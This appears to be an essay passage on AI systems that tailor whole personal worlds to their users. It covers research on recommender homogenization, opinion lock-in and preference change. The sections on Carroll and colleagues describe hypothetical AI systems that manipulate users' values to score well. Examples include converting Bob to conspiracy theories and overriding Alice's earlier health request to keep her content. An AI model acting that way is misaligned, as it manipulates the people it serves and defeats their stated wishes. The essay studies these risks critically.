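Each of these studies reproduces part of what a curator might do. Cheng, Rathje, Ibrahim and their colleagues tested an agreeable adviser. Kirk and colleagues tested a companion that seeks a relationship, and Akbulut and colleagues tested one that remembers. Williams and Carroll simulated a system that learns from approval. None of these systems controlled what happened to people between conversations or whom else they met, and participants could always talk to somebody else.

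The amount of contact was also small. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over four weeks. An occupant would spend that long with the curator on the first morning. Sharma and colleagues had a year of feedback, but it came from separate conversations and did not track individual users. None of these studies followed anyone for more than six weeks, while Ann's change took four years.

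## Do tailored worlds make people more alike, or fix each person in place?

Personal worlds could make people's values more alike, and could also keep each person wanting exactly what they wanted on arrival. These worries seem to contradict each other, but both could come true. Homogenization concerns how much values differ between people, while entrenchment concerns one person's values over time and is easiest to see when those values stop changing.

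Suppose the three occupants who entered their worlds at 2, 5 and 9 on the scale from solitude to company are at 9, 2 and 5 respectively ten years later. All three have changed their minds, but the spread of their scores is the same, so a survey that reported only the spread would not show the change.

| | Values keep moving | Values stay put |
|---|---|---|
| Wide spread | People disagree and go on revising their views (2, 5, 9 becomes 9, 2, 5) | People disagree, and nobody changes (2, 5, 9 stays 2, 5, 9) |
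| Narrow spread | Everyone moves together, as with fashions (5, 5, 6 becomes 8, 8, 9) | Everyone agrees, and nobody changes (5, 5, 6 stays 5, 5, 6) |

It would be easy to overlook that nobody in a diverse population was changing their values, because measures of diversity would stay high. One person keeping the same values doesn't prove entrenchment. But over thirty years, some people in a large population would normally be persuaded of something new. If none were, they had probably stopped hearing objections or considering them.

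### Two people, sixty degrees apart

Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, each item a person likes pulls their taste towards it. This can draw people together or hold them in place, depending on what the curator serves. Suppose Tom's and Ann's tastes are 60 degrees apart, and the curator repeatedly serves both of them an item exactly midway. The item is 30 degrees from each taste, so both rate it 0.87 the first time. With η = 0.1, each exposure divides the tangent of that angle by 1.1. After 25 exposures, the tangent has fallen from 0.577 to about 0.053, which puts each taste about 3 degrees from the item and leaves Tom and Ann about 6 degrees apart.

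If each of them gets items that match their own taste exactly, neither taste moves, so they stay 60 degrees apart.

A system that chooses from a fixed catalogue is more likely to offer people an item midway between their tastes. A film studio needs a large audience to recover its costs, so it has reason to make films that many people will like reasonably well. A recommender also has more data about popular items. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) models this as a popularity default, in which the system recommends a hit when it can't tell who would like a less popular title. A curator could instead make items for each person. *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) describes an early step, a system that generates pictures to suit a user's taste instead of searching a catalogue.

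Made-to-order items could still make people more alike if the same AI model produced them all. Suppose the model's house style lies midway between Tom's and Ann's tastes, and each item misses its owner's taste by one degree towards that style. Each item then turns its owner's taste by about 0.09 degrees. After about 330 items, their tastes meet at the house style, although both have rated every item 0.9998 and neither has seen anything made for the other.

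| Items served to each | Same midway item | Exact matches | Near-matches with a shared lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° apart | 60° apart | 60° apart |
| 10 | 25° | 60° | 58° |
| 25 | 6° | 60° | 55° |
| 100 | 0° | 60° | 42° |
| 330 | 0° | 60° | 0° |

In this model, a smaller lean toward the middle means that people's tastes still converge there, but later. Real tastes may shift less, since a strong enough pull back to a person's own baseline would stop the drift before it reached the middle.

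### What recommenders do to variety

Researchers have long argued about whether recommenders make people more alike, but they have mostly measured what people watch, buy or play rather than what they value. An early simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) compared the choices of 100 users with the choices they would have made under ideal recommendations. When the recommender learned from users only once, their choices became slightly more alike, but the effect then faded. When it kept retraining on choices it had already influenced, users' choices became more alike than under ideal recommendations, with no matching gain in satisfaction. The simulation held users' preferences fixed, so it shows that people can behave more alike while still wanting different things.

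In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) simulated 1,000 users and measured both how much their average choices differed and how widely each user chose. Recommendations based on past consumption drew everyone towards mainstream items, which reduced the differences between users but hardly changed each user's range. When users instead had accurate information about every item's quality and genre, they stayed near their own tastes and far from one another, and each chose from a narrow range. A good curator would probably have a similar effect, since it could identify which items suited its occupant.

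A person can have a fairly wide range of tastes without changing over time, like someone who alternates between westerns and documentaries for forty years. But a narrow range leaves fewer chances to discover a new taste.

Experiments on real platforms have produced conflicting results. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks, some saw podcasts that an algorithm picked using their music history, while others saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personalization raised podcast listening by 29 percent. Among people who listened, it reduced the variety of categories each person heard by 11.5 percent and increased the differences between listeners by 6 percent. People in the personalized group also chose from a slightly narrower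 range in parts of the app that the experiment did not alter. This may reflect a change in taste, but personalization had also drawn in extra listeners, so the two groups were not strictly comparable.

An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, which Holtz and colleagues discuss, found nearly the reverse. Recommendations left each person's variety unchanged or slightly wider, but concentrated total sales on fewer products. Holtz and colleagues give an example of how both can happen at once. If four people each consume a different product, A, B, C or D, and all switch to consuming both A and B, each person's variety doubles but everyone now consumes the same things.

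The conflict may arise partly because the studies made different comparisons. Spotify compared its personalized list with a list of hits, and almost any personalized list will make people's choices differ more from one another than a list of hits does. The furniture seller Wayfair made a similar comparison, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), and found that personalized recommendations made searches and sales across the site more varied. Lee and Hosanagar instead compared having recommendations with having none.

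Better algorithms seem to widen variety further. In an experiment with more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers, Aridor and colleagues compared a frozen version of the recommender with one that the company kept improving for 60 days. The improvements moved viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that returning to the kind of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier would reduce variety and lower engagement by 4 percent. The researchers who ran the experiment all worked for Netflix. Their results also show how viewing was spread across titles, not how much viewers differed from one another. If four viewers all watched titles A, B, C and D, viewing would be spread evenly across the titles, but all four people would have watched the same things.

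Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, tested eight recommenders on simulated people over two simulated years, starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories. At the end, people who had relied more on recommendations often had more varied histories. But month by month, individual variety shrank at every level of reliance, including none, so the recommender can't be the only cause. In the model, people choosing for themselves drew 40 percent of their options from what they had consumed most. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, had also simulated users whose choices narrowed without recommendations. Recommendations countered the narrowing but made users more like one another.

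The size of the catalogue also seems to affect how much recommenders make people alike. In Barlacchi and colleagues' Amazon simulations, which had 1,448 items for 1,021 customers, three of the recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between customers' purchases when customers relied on them completely. The Last.fm simulations had 9,254 artists for 366 listeners, and no recommender raised the overlap by more than about 15 percent. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) reports a model in which more items and more categories reduced homogenization, while more accurate recommendations increased it. A personal world would have an unlimited supply of items and very accurate recommendations, so that model alone isn't enough to tell which effect would be larger.

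*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) comes a little closer to made-to-order content by simulating recommenders that generate a code for the next item piece by piece, instead of matching users to items directly. These recommenders were less likely than conventional ones to make users steadily more alike, though each user's range still usually narrowed. On data about office products, one finished with a homogenization score of 0.014, compared with 0.050 and 0.037 for two conventional recommenders. But the codes stand for existing products, so nobody in the simulation received newly made content.

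On balance, this research suggests that personal worlds are more likely to keep people's tastes different than to make them more alike. But it tested almost no content made for one person, so it offers little evidence about what would happen if the same AI model made everything.

### Do AI models share a house style?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Different models' answers were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave identical mottos.

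Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that such figures exaggerate the sameness. The original study compared them only with the similarity between unrelated answers, which is about 0.1 and which Jiang and colleagues describe as just a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 simply because they share a subject, format and tone. Between 20 and 32 percent of them exceed 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Some sameness remains, but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers would suggest.

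It is also unclear whether people's answers would vary more than models' answers do. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the answers mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, then set the results aside because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Of the 12 topics they tested, time drew some of the least varied answers.

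The wording of a request can make models' answers less alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A curator's instructions could be far more detailed, since they could describe a whole person.

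*Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) argues that such details counteract sameness, but its figures suggest that human involvement matters more. A hundred campaigns that an AI made alone scored 31.8 on a creativity measure the study uses to gauge variation in content. Campaigns made with a human partner scored 53.7 when the AI was generic and 52.3 when it was personalized. An occupant who only rates the curator's work would contribute less than those partners did, so the variety of that work might be closer to that of the campaigns the AI made alone.

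Similar wording doesn't necessarily produce similar values. A million occupants could all hear time compared to a river and still disagree about how to spend it. The shared tendency in Tom and Ann's example would affect their values only if it extended to which traits the stories in their worlds reward, such as ambition or modesty, and none of these studies measured that.

### When an AI learns from the people it advises

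People could also become more alike because one AI learns from all of them and advises all of them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, the AI and each person make their own noisy measurements. Each person combines their measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines its own measurements with everyone's estimates. The people do not talk to one another.

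The trust matrix is a grid of numbers showing how much weight each party puts on another's stated confidence. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other party, 1 means trusting them as much as oneself, and anything higher means trusting them more. The AI gives each person the weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI the weight λ₂. Every other weight is 0.

Everyone mistakenly treats what they hear as independent evidence. The AI's estimate already contains what Tom told it, so when he adopts part of that estimate, he counts his own opinion twice. He then reports his revised opinion to the AI, which passes it on to everyone, including him.

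To see when this gets out of hand, suppose the AI gains one unit of confidence. Each person takes on λ₂ units of it and passes back λ₁ times that amount. With N − 1 people, the AI gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units of its own confidence. If this is less than 1, the echo fades and new measurements correct the early errors. If it is more than 1, the echo grows exponentially and swamps the new measurements, which add confidence only at a steady rate. Qiu and colleagues prove that the threshold is

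(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Above it, the probability that people's estimates settle on the truth is zero. At or below it, the probability is one.

With 100 people and one AI, N is 101 and the condition for lock-in is 100λ₁λ₂ > 1, so trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. The people and the AI could each discount what they hear from the other by almost 90 percent, and the group would still become certain of something false. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other forces work against lock-in, including fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

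### A simulated crowd and a year of chats

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in words, using GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people held opinions on four contested questions from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read all the opinions and sent back a combined view, and the people updated their own. On every question, opinions bunched near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one question, people started in two camps, with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9.

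The researchers had told the characters to consult the authority and had told them how much to trust it, so some convergence was to be expected. Language models are also doubtful stand-ins for people. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) used three other models to play about 1,200 characters with values taken from real answers to an international survey. When the characters debated in pairs, more than half failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2 to 7 percent drifted later. This suggests that simulated people may reflect the model's own leanings before anyone tries to persuade them, though it doesn't refute the lock-in simulation, because the debates had no central authority.

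Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Variety fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

They also checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which would have learned from more recent human writing. On their main measure, variety turned downwards at all three switches, but at one switch, four of the five other measures showed no significant change. Among the most active 1 percent of users, whom the researchers tracked individually, version changes were associated with lower variety on all six measures. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (P = 0.07).

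This is weak evidence that the chatbots narrowed their users' values. The topics people raise with a chatbot are not the same as their values, and someone may stop asking about religion because they have found an answer they like. Something else may also have changed around the same dates. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

### Does personalization only shrink the echo chamber?

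The chatbots in that study served everyone, whereas a curator would learn mainly from one person. Qiu and colleagues say that personalizing a language model would replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user, since lock-in can occur with any number of parties, but their threshold only partly supports this claim.

With one person and one AI, N is 2, and lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ > 1. If each discounts the other's opinion even slightly, the product is below 1 and the person reaches the truth. Suppose trust is 0.5 in each direction. If a hundred people share an AI, the left-hand side of the threshold condition is 25, so they lock in. If each person has a separate AI, it is only 0.25, so personalization eliminates the echo chamber.

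But a personal world could bring it back. A curator that exists to serve its occupant might give the occupant's opinions a weight of 2, and the occupant might give a superintelligent adviser a weight of 0.6, for a product of 1.2. Simulated company could have the same effect with much less trust. Suppose Ann talks things over with 20 simulated neighbours who each pick up her opinions, and she treats them as independent. The trust matrix has the same shape as before, but with Ann at the centre instead of the AI. The condition becomes 20λ₁λ₂ > 1, so trust of just over 0.22 in each direction is enough.

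Occupants whose beliefs locked in separately would probably not end up with the same belief, because the result depends on early errors, which would differ from world to world. They could go on disagreeing with each other and still be as unable to change their minds as people who share an AI, who would end up agreeing.

Even below the threshold, people reach the truth only because their own measurements are independent of the AI and correct on average. A musician whose adviser exaggerates her popularity can check by counting the empty seats at her next concert. But Ann's curator also supplies her audience, so if it makes every hall a third fuller than her playing merits, she will overestimate her popularity no matter how little she trusts what it tells her.

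The model is about questions of fact, which have true answers that people can get wrong. There may be no true answer to whether Ann should care more about music or applause, in which case it is unclear what it would mean for her to lock in to a false value. Her confidence could still grow in the same way. The curator would infer what she values from what she says, and she would learn what she values partly from the life it gave her, so both could become certain of something that began as a passing mood.

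## Should the world serve the occupant's earlier, present or later wishes?

Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper with the case of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget those instructions and order her fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides the present Alice, who is the only one it can serve. If it places the order, it defeats the purpose of her first request, which she presumably made with such a moment in mind. Appealing to her autonomy doesn't settle which request to follow, because both are hers. The philosopher Pettigrew observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that theorists have hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy.

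In a second version of the case, the developers have trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her to eat well, so it ignores her first request and supports her habit. She ends up truly content, although the earlier Alice would have been horrified. The assistant helped determine who Alice became, and so what would satisfy her, and a curator would have that power throughout an occupant's life.

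### When a person's selves disagree

A policy specifies what a system should do in every situation. Carroll and colleagues find the best policy according to one set of wishes by scoring every step against those wishes, including steps at which the person would want something else. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every set of wishes the person could come to hold.

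A system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and his wishes before and after the change would conflict sharply. By his ordinary wishes, being left alone for ten steps is worth 100, and being shown conspiracy theories for ten steps is worth −1,000. By his converted wishes, being left alone is worth −1,000 and being shown the theories is worth 1,000.

A person's wishes can change without making it unclear which ones to serve. If flattery makes someone rate everything more generously, but they would always rather go without it, then not flattering them is best by their wishes both before and after the change. When it is unclear which wishes to serve, better measurement won't settle the question. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every set of wishes and how each one arises, yet it still has to choose which set counts.

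They compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system.

| Objective | Rule | Attraction | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Score each moment by the person's wishes at that moment | Whoever lives through a moment judges it | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final | Score everything by the person's wishes at the end | People often refine their wishes over time | Permits any influence that ends in approval |
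| Initial | Score everything by the person's wishes at the start | Seems to leave nothing to gain from changing them | Can lock the person in, or push them away from those wishes |
| Natural shifts | Score each moment by the wishes the person would have had without the system | Leaves room for ordinary growth | Gives up on growth beyond that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Serve present wishes, but only in ways that leave their natural course unchanged | Rules out influence | Often allows nothing but inaction |
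| Myopic | Score only the next step, by present wishes | Ignores later wishes that the system could exploit | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | Score everything by one set of wishes, chosen as correct | Works well if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose, and serving those wishes can push the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | Use only policies that every possible self likes at least as much as inaction, and pick one that nobody could improve for one self without making it worse for another | Harms no self | Often allows nothing but inaction |

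The final objective is even more permissive than the real-time one, which favours converting Bob only when the system looks more than two steps ahead. Under the final objective, one step is enough, because a single showing converts Bob and he then scores it at 100, whereas if left alone he scores that at 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

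ParetoUD protects Bob, since ordinary Bob would veto every conspiracy theory. But it also stops the AI personal trainer from nudging Diana, whose scores are identical to his. Any objective based only on the scores must give the same result for both, so a designer who wants to treat them differently needs other information. One could reply that the scores are incomplete and should already reflect whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but doubt that anyone could elicit all of that information in practice.

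### Holding an occupant to their first wishes

Serving the wishes an occupant arrives with looks like a natural safeguard, because the curator seems to have no reason to tamper with later wishes if they don't affect the score.

A curator that serves the occupant's earlier wishes has a reason to prevent those wishes from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man named Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. In another of their scenarios, a cooking game, doing a task makes the player enjoy it more. The player at first cares only about the score and about serving finished dishes. When they wander across the kitchen, they could easily raise the score by carrying an onion back to the pot. But they would then develop a taste for handling onions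 and serve fewer dishes, so a robot that serves their first wishes blocks their way. A curator with the same objective might make sure that Ann, who arrived as a classical cellist, never came across a good jazz band.

Asking the occupant again every year might not help, because if the curator has kept them from changing, they may repeat the wishes they started with.

The same objective can also drive a person away from their first wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. The best policy by his first wishes is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though every day as a poet scores −10 by his new wishes. This would remain the best policy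 however miserable he became, because the objective gives his misery no weight.

### An ideal self as the judge

Yampolskiy's Personal CEV, the wishes the occupant would have if better informed, is a privileged set of wishes. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's original CEV in the same category. Choosing Personal CEV assumes that the better-informed wishes have authority over all others, including the occupant's actual wishes, and that the curator can find out what they are.

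Carroll and colleagues doubt both assumptions. Some differences between a person's earlier and later wishes may remain however much the person learns. They also see only two ways to discover a person's true wishes. The first is for a system to correct what people say and do for their biases, but that requires an accurate account of how human judgement goes wrong, and they cite earlier work showing that a system can't learn this in general. The second is to put the person into an ideal state of mind and ask. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who in 1952 proposed judging moral questions from such a standpoint, thought an ideal observer would have to know and perceive everything.

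No such Ann will ever exist, so nobody could check the curator's estimate by asking her. The actual Ann could object, but the curator might treat her objection as a sign of how much she still had to learn.

The timing of the calculation also matters. If the curator works out Ann's CEV once, when she arrives, any mistake will last as long as she lives there. Yampolskiy wants the world to adjust dynamically, which suggests repeating the calculation as she changes. But then the result depends on the current Ann, whom the curator has helped to form. Derek's problem could arise in either case, since the life an ideal Ann would choose might turn the actual Ann into someone who hated it.

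### No life to compare with

Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how the person's wishes would have developed without the system. A personal world has no such baseline, which makes influence hard to measure. The natural shifts, constrained real-time and ParetoUD objectives also depend on what would happen without the system, so a curator can't apply them until somebody chooses a baseline.

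The choice can determine what the curator is allowed to do. Suppose Ann could become either a craftsman or a performer, and each of these selves would score three possible lives as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Life | Ann as a craftsman | Ann as a performer |
|---|---|---|
| An empty world | 0 | 0 |
| The life she left | 6 | 4 |
| A world full of easy concerts | 3 | 9 |

The easy concerts pass ParetoUD's first requirement when compared with an empty world, because both selves prefer the concerts, but they fail it when compared with the life she left, because the craftsman loses three points.

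Almost any life is better than the empty world that inaction would leave, so using that world as the baseline would permit almost anything. The life Ann left is a more demanding baseline, but it grows harder to estimate and may stop being available. Her friends and her old orchestra may have moved into worlds of their own, so the life she would have had outside depends on how many other people accepted the same offer.

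A third possible baseline is a world with the same village and teachers that has stopped adapting to Ann's ratings. This resembles the chronological feed in the experiment on X, and it would separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of the world itself. But this baseline would count all of the village's influence on Ann as natural, even though somebody designed the village.

Carroll and colleagues advise more caution about influence wherever inaction is hard to define. A cautious feed can show less, but a curator has to put somebody in the house next to Ann's. Whoever it chooses will affect her, so it can't avoid influencing her.

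### Parfit on wishes that have passed

Philosophers have long asked how to treat a person's changing wishes, usually in cases where that person makes the decision without a machine. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) examines the view that a rational person tries to fulfil all the desires they have at any point in their life.

Parfit imagines that for fifty years he works to save Venice and pays into a preservation fund. His two strongest desires are that the city should survive and that he should be one of its saviours, and he wants both even if he later stops caring. Then a new passion takes over, and he stops caring. He has only a few years left, so on a view that counts both the strength and the duration of desires, his old desires outweigh everything he will want from now on. The view implies that it would be irrational to stop paying, although he will never again want to pay. Parfit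 thinks this should embarrass anyone who holds the view.

Parfit agrees that people can usually ignore a past desire if it rested on a judgement they now reject. But many desires fade without any change of judgement. Parfit himself wanted above all to be a poet from the age of 7 to 24, and later lost the wish without ever deciding that poetry mattered less. His case differs from that of Derek, Carroll and colleagues' example, who turns against poetry by living as a poet. Parfit finds it hard to believe that his old wish gives him a strong reason to write poems now. But he asks why, if a desire can lose its force because it is past, people must give full weight to desires they don't have yet.

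Parfit argues that a person's present values have priority over their past and future ones. In an example he takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man loves risk and spontaneity but expects to care about security and status in twenty years. If he thinks those later values are worthless, it would be irrational to give them the same weight as his present ones. Parfit makes an exception for people who believe they are becoming less wise, who should give more weight to what they used to value. He notes that many poets make worse and worse selections from their own work.

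This seems to support serving present wishes, but Parfit's argument concerns a person deciding for themselves. The newly arrived Ann may give priority to music, and the later Ann to applause. Both would be reasoning as Parfit recommends, and his argument doesn't settle which of them the curator should bring about. His exception doesn't help either, because the contented Ann doesn't believe she has become less wise.

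Parfit also considers the doubt about whether a person's present values are the right ones. He replies that this doubt, if it is justified, supports giving weight to other people's values as well as to one's own past and future values. An occupant who took the doubt seriously would need contact with people who disagreed, but personal worlds are designed to let occupants avoid such people.

### Giving every self a share

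*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018, the draft of a book published in 2019) treats a person as a group of their past, present and future selves. Each self scores the possible outcomes, and the person chooses by a weighted average of those scores. A self's weight may depend on whether it made sacrifices that benefit the present self, how closely the two are psychologically connected, and how similar their values are.

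Pettigrew's case for counting past selves begins with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her. Roshni is leaning slightly against university, but her grandmother wanted her to go, and Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably let that wish decide the matter. He compares her with Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music, giving up time with her friends to do so. Two weeks ago, Blandine came to care much more about physics. The skills that won her a place to study it came partly from the sacrifices of past selves who wanted to be musicians. Pettigrew argues that someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves owes it to those selves to give their preferences some weight.

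One could object that Blandine abandoned her old values, whereas the grandmother died with hers intact. Pettigrew replies that each past self also ceased to exist with its values intact. This reply won't convince anyone who thinks of Blandine as a single person who changed her mind.

In Ann's case, the choice depends on how much weight each self gets. The craftsman rated an evening of hard practice at 8 and an easy concert at 3, while the performer rated them at 2 and 9. If only these two selves count and the craftsman has weight w, practice scores 2 + 6w and the concert scores 9 − 6w. Practice wins only if w is above 7/12, or about 58 percent. Ann's years of hard practice are the kind of sacrifice that should give the craftsman some weight, but Pettigrew's theory doesn't determine whether that weight should be above 7/12. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a short summary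 of his view, he says that the duty to other selves "leaves a lot of wiggle room".

The weighted average has one advantage over the real-time objective as a goal for a curator, because each self judges the whole life and not only its own moment. Suppose a system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step. The ordinary Bob of the first step scores that whole life at −100 per step, and the converted Bobs who follow score it at 100. If the system leaves him alone, every Bob scores his life at 10 per step. Showing him conspiracy theories gets the higher weighted average only if the first Bob has less than 45 percent of the weight, however long the horizon. Under the real-time objective, his objection matters less as the horizon grows.

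But 45 percent is a large weight to give one self among thousands. If Bob arrived already converted, every self in the life full of conspiracy theories would approve of that life, so no choice of weights would favour leaving him alone. A curator that recalculated the weights every day from that day's Bob might also lead him away from his original values in small steps, since each day's Bob would closely resemble the next.

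### Wishes about lives one hasn't tried

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned any other way, or changes what they value. Becoming a parent may do both. Nudges steer people's choices by presenting the options differently without removing any. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it steers would later judge, after careful and well-informed reflection, that they were better off. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes an objection to this proposal that Paul and Sunstein together based on transformative experiences.

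Suppose a government nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting a child. They come to love the child and are sincerely glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test only because it changed the values the person uses to judge it. For the same reason, Ann's contentment with her concerts is weak evidence in her curator's favour.

Requiring a person's approval both before and after a change seems fairer, but sometimes no option would get both. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. The novel would meet her present standards, but writing it would raise them, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. A curator that needed Cheragh's approval at both times could neither encourage nor discourage the novel.

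Paul's idea also complicates Personal CEV. If Ann can learn what a certain life is like only by experiencing it, then a version of her who knows what it is like has already had that experience, and it may have changed her values. What she would want with full knowledge could then depend on the order in which she learned things.

### Asking for reasons

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses the same difficulty for AI advisors that help people live by their own values. Lang's advisor would keep two models of its user, one of who they are and one of who they hope to become, and would give advice aimed at narrowing the gap. The Anchoring Problem is the question of how the advisor should respond when the user's account of their values changes. It can "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user began with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever the user says now.

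Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish that a host has offered. The advisor mentions the user's hope of giving up meat, and the user replies that this isn't who they are. Lang gives three possible explanations: the advisor may have misunderstood the user from the start, the user's values may have changed, or the user may still hold the old values and be making excuses for a lapse. An honest user can help the advisor distinguish the first two by saying whether they never held the value or no longer hold it. Excuses are harder to identify because they can sound exactly like either answer.

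Lang's answer is co-reasoning, in which the advisor and the user give each other reasons. The advisor asks what has changed, and demands a fuller explanation when a change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated. A feeling of having betrayed oneself suggests a lapse, while a feeling of distance from the old ideal suggests a real revision. Neither sign is conclusive. Huckleberry Finn, for example, felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, although he was right to help. If the evidence is unclear, the advisor leaves its models unchanged and waits.

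This would suit Alice, whose second request openly contradicts her first. It would probably miss what happened to Ann, because her values changed in small steps over four years, and each step had an obvious motive in the success of the last concert. An advisor can wait, withholding its agreement and leaving the decision to the user, but a curator has to provide some kind of world in the meantime.

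Lang's argument also depends on users having a life outside the conversation. He answers the objection that such advisors would shut people in with their own opinions by saying that many would send their users out to meet other influences. He acknowledges that people may accept an AI's claims about who they are and then grow to fit them, and that isolated people are probably at greater risk. The occupant of a personal world lives alone by default, and the curator might have created everyone they could go out to meet.

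### When the curator's picture lags behind

Lang's advisor would often have to decide whether to update its picture of the user. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model what happens when a personal assistant updates continuously but slowly. They cite both Paul and Pettigrew in arguing against freezing people's preferences.

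In the model, V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would suit the person's social environment. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. V moves a fraction α of the way towards M, because the assistant influences the person, and a fraction w of the way towards E, because the person learns from experience. The full model also includes influence from neighbours and random exploration.

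Suppose E moves steadily by an amount v at each step, and leave out neighbours and exploration. Once everything is moving at the same speed, M must trail V by v/λ, since a smaller gap would not move it fast enough. The assistant therefore pulls the person back by αv/λ at each step, and experience has to make up for that as well as supplying the forward movement v. The person ends up behind their environment by

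(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

If v is 0.01 and w is 0.1, someone without an assistant trails by 0.1. With an assistant whose α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, they trail by 0.5. If the assistant learns ten times faster (λ = 0.5), the gap falls to 0.14.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people and circumstances change. They warn of "trust traps", in which a person and an assistant who have both fallen behind these changes go on trusting each other. This can happen in their model because people use an assistant more when it agrees with them. The model assumes this backward pull, and they have not measured it in real users. They do not claim that fitting in with one's surroundings is morally right, since resisting them can sometimes be a duty.

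Even in a trust trap, E keeps pulling the person forward because neither the person nor the assistant controls it. In a personal world, the curator would control E too. If it arranged Ann's surroundings to suit its picture of her, E would equal M, and experience would pull her towards that picture, as the curator's own influence did. If the picture were accurate, neither pull would move her. Neighbours could still change her mind, though the curator would supply them too.

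## When is a change of values the occupant's own?

Ann approves of who she has become, but she judges the change by values that the change gave her. If her curator had made chess or solitude rewarding instead, she would probably have approved of becoming a chess player or a recluse.

Philosophers have therefore tried to distinguish growth from manipulation by how a change came about, or by how it fits with the rest of the person's mind. We can test each proposal against Ann's case. Her curator made easy concerts more rewarding than hard practice, but nobody lied to her or interfered with her brain.

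### The fox and the grapes

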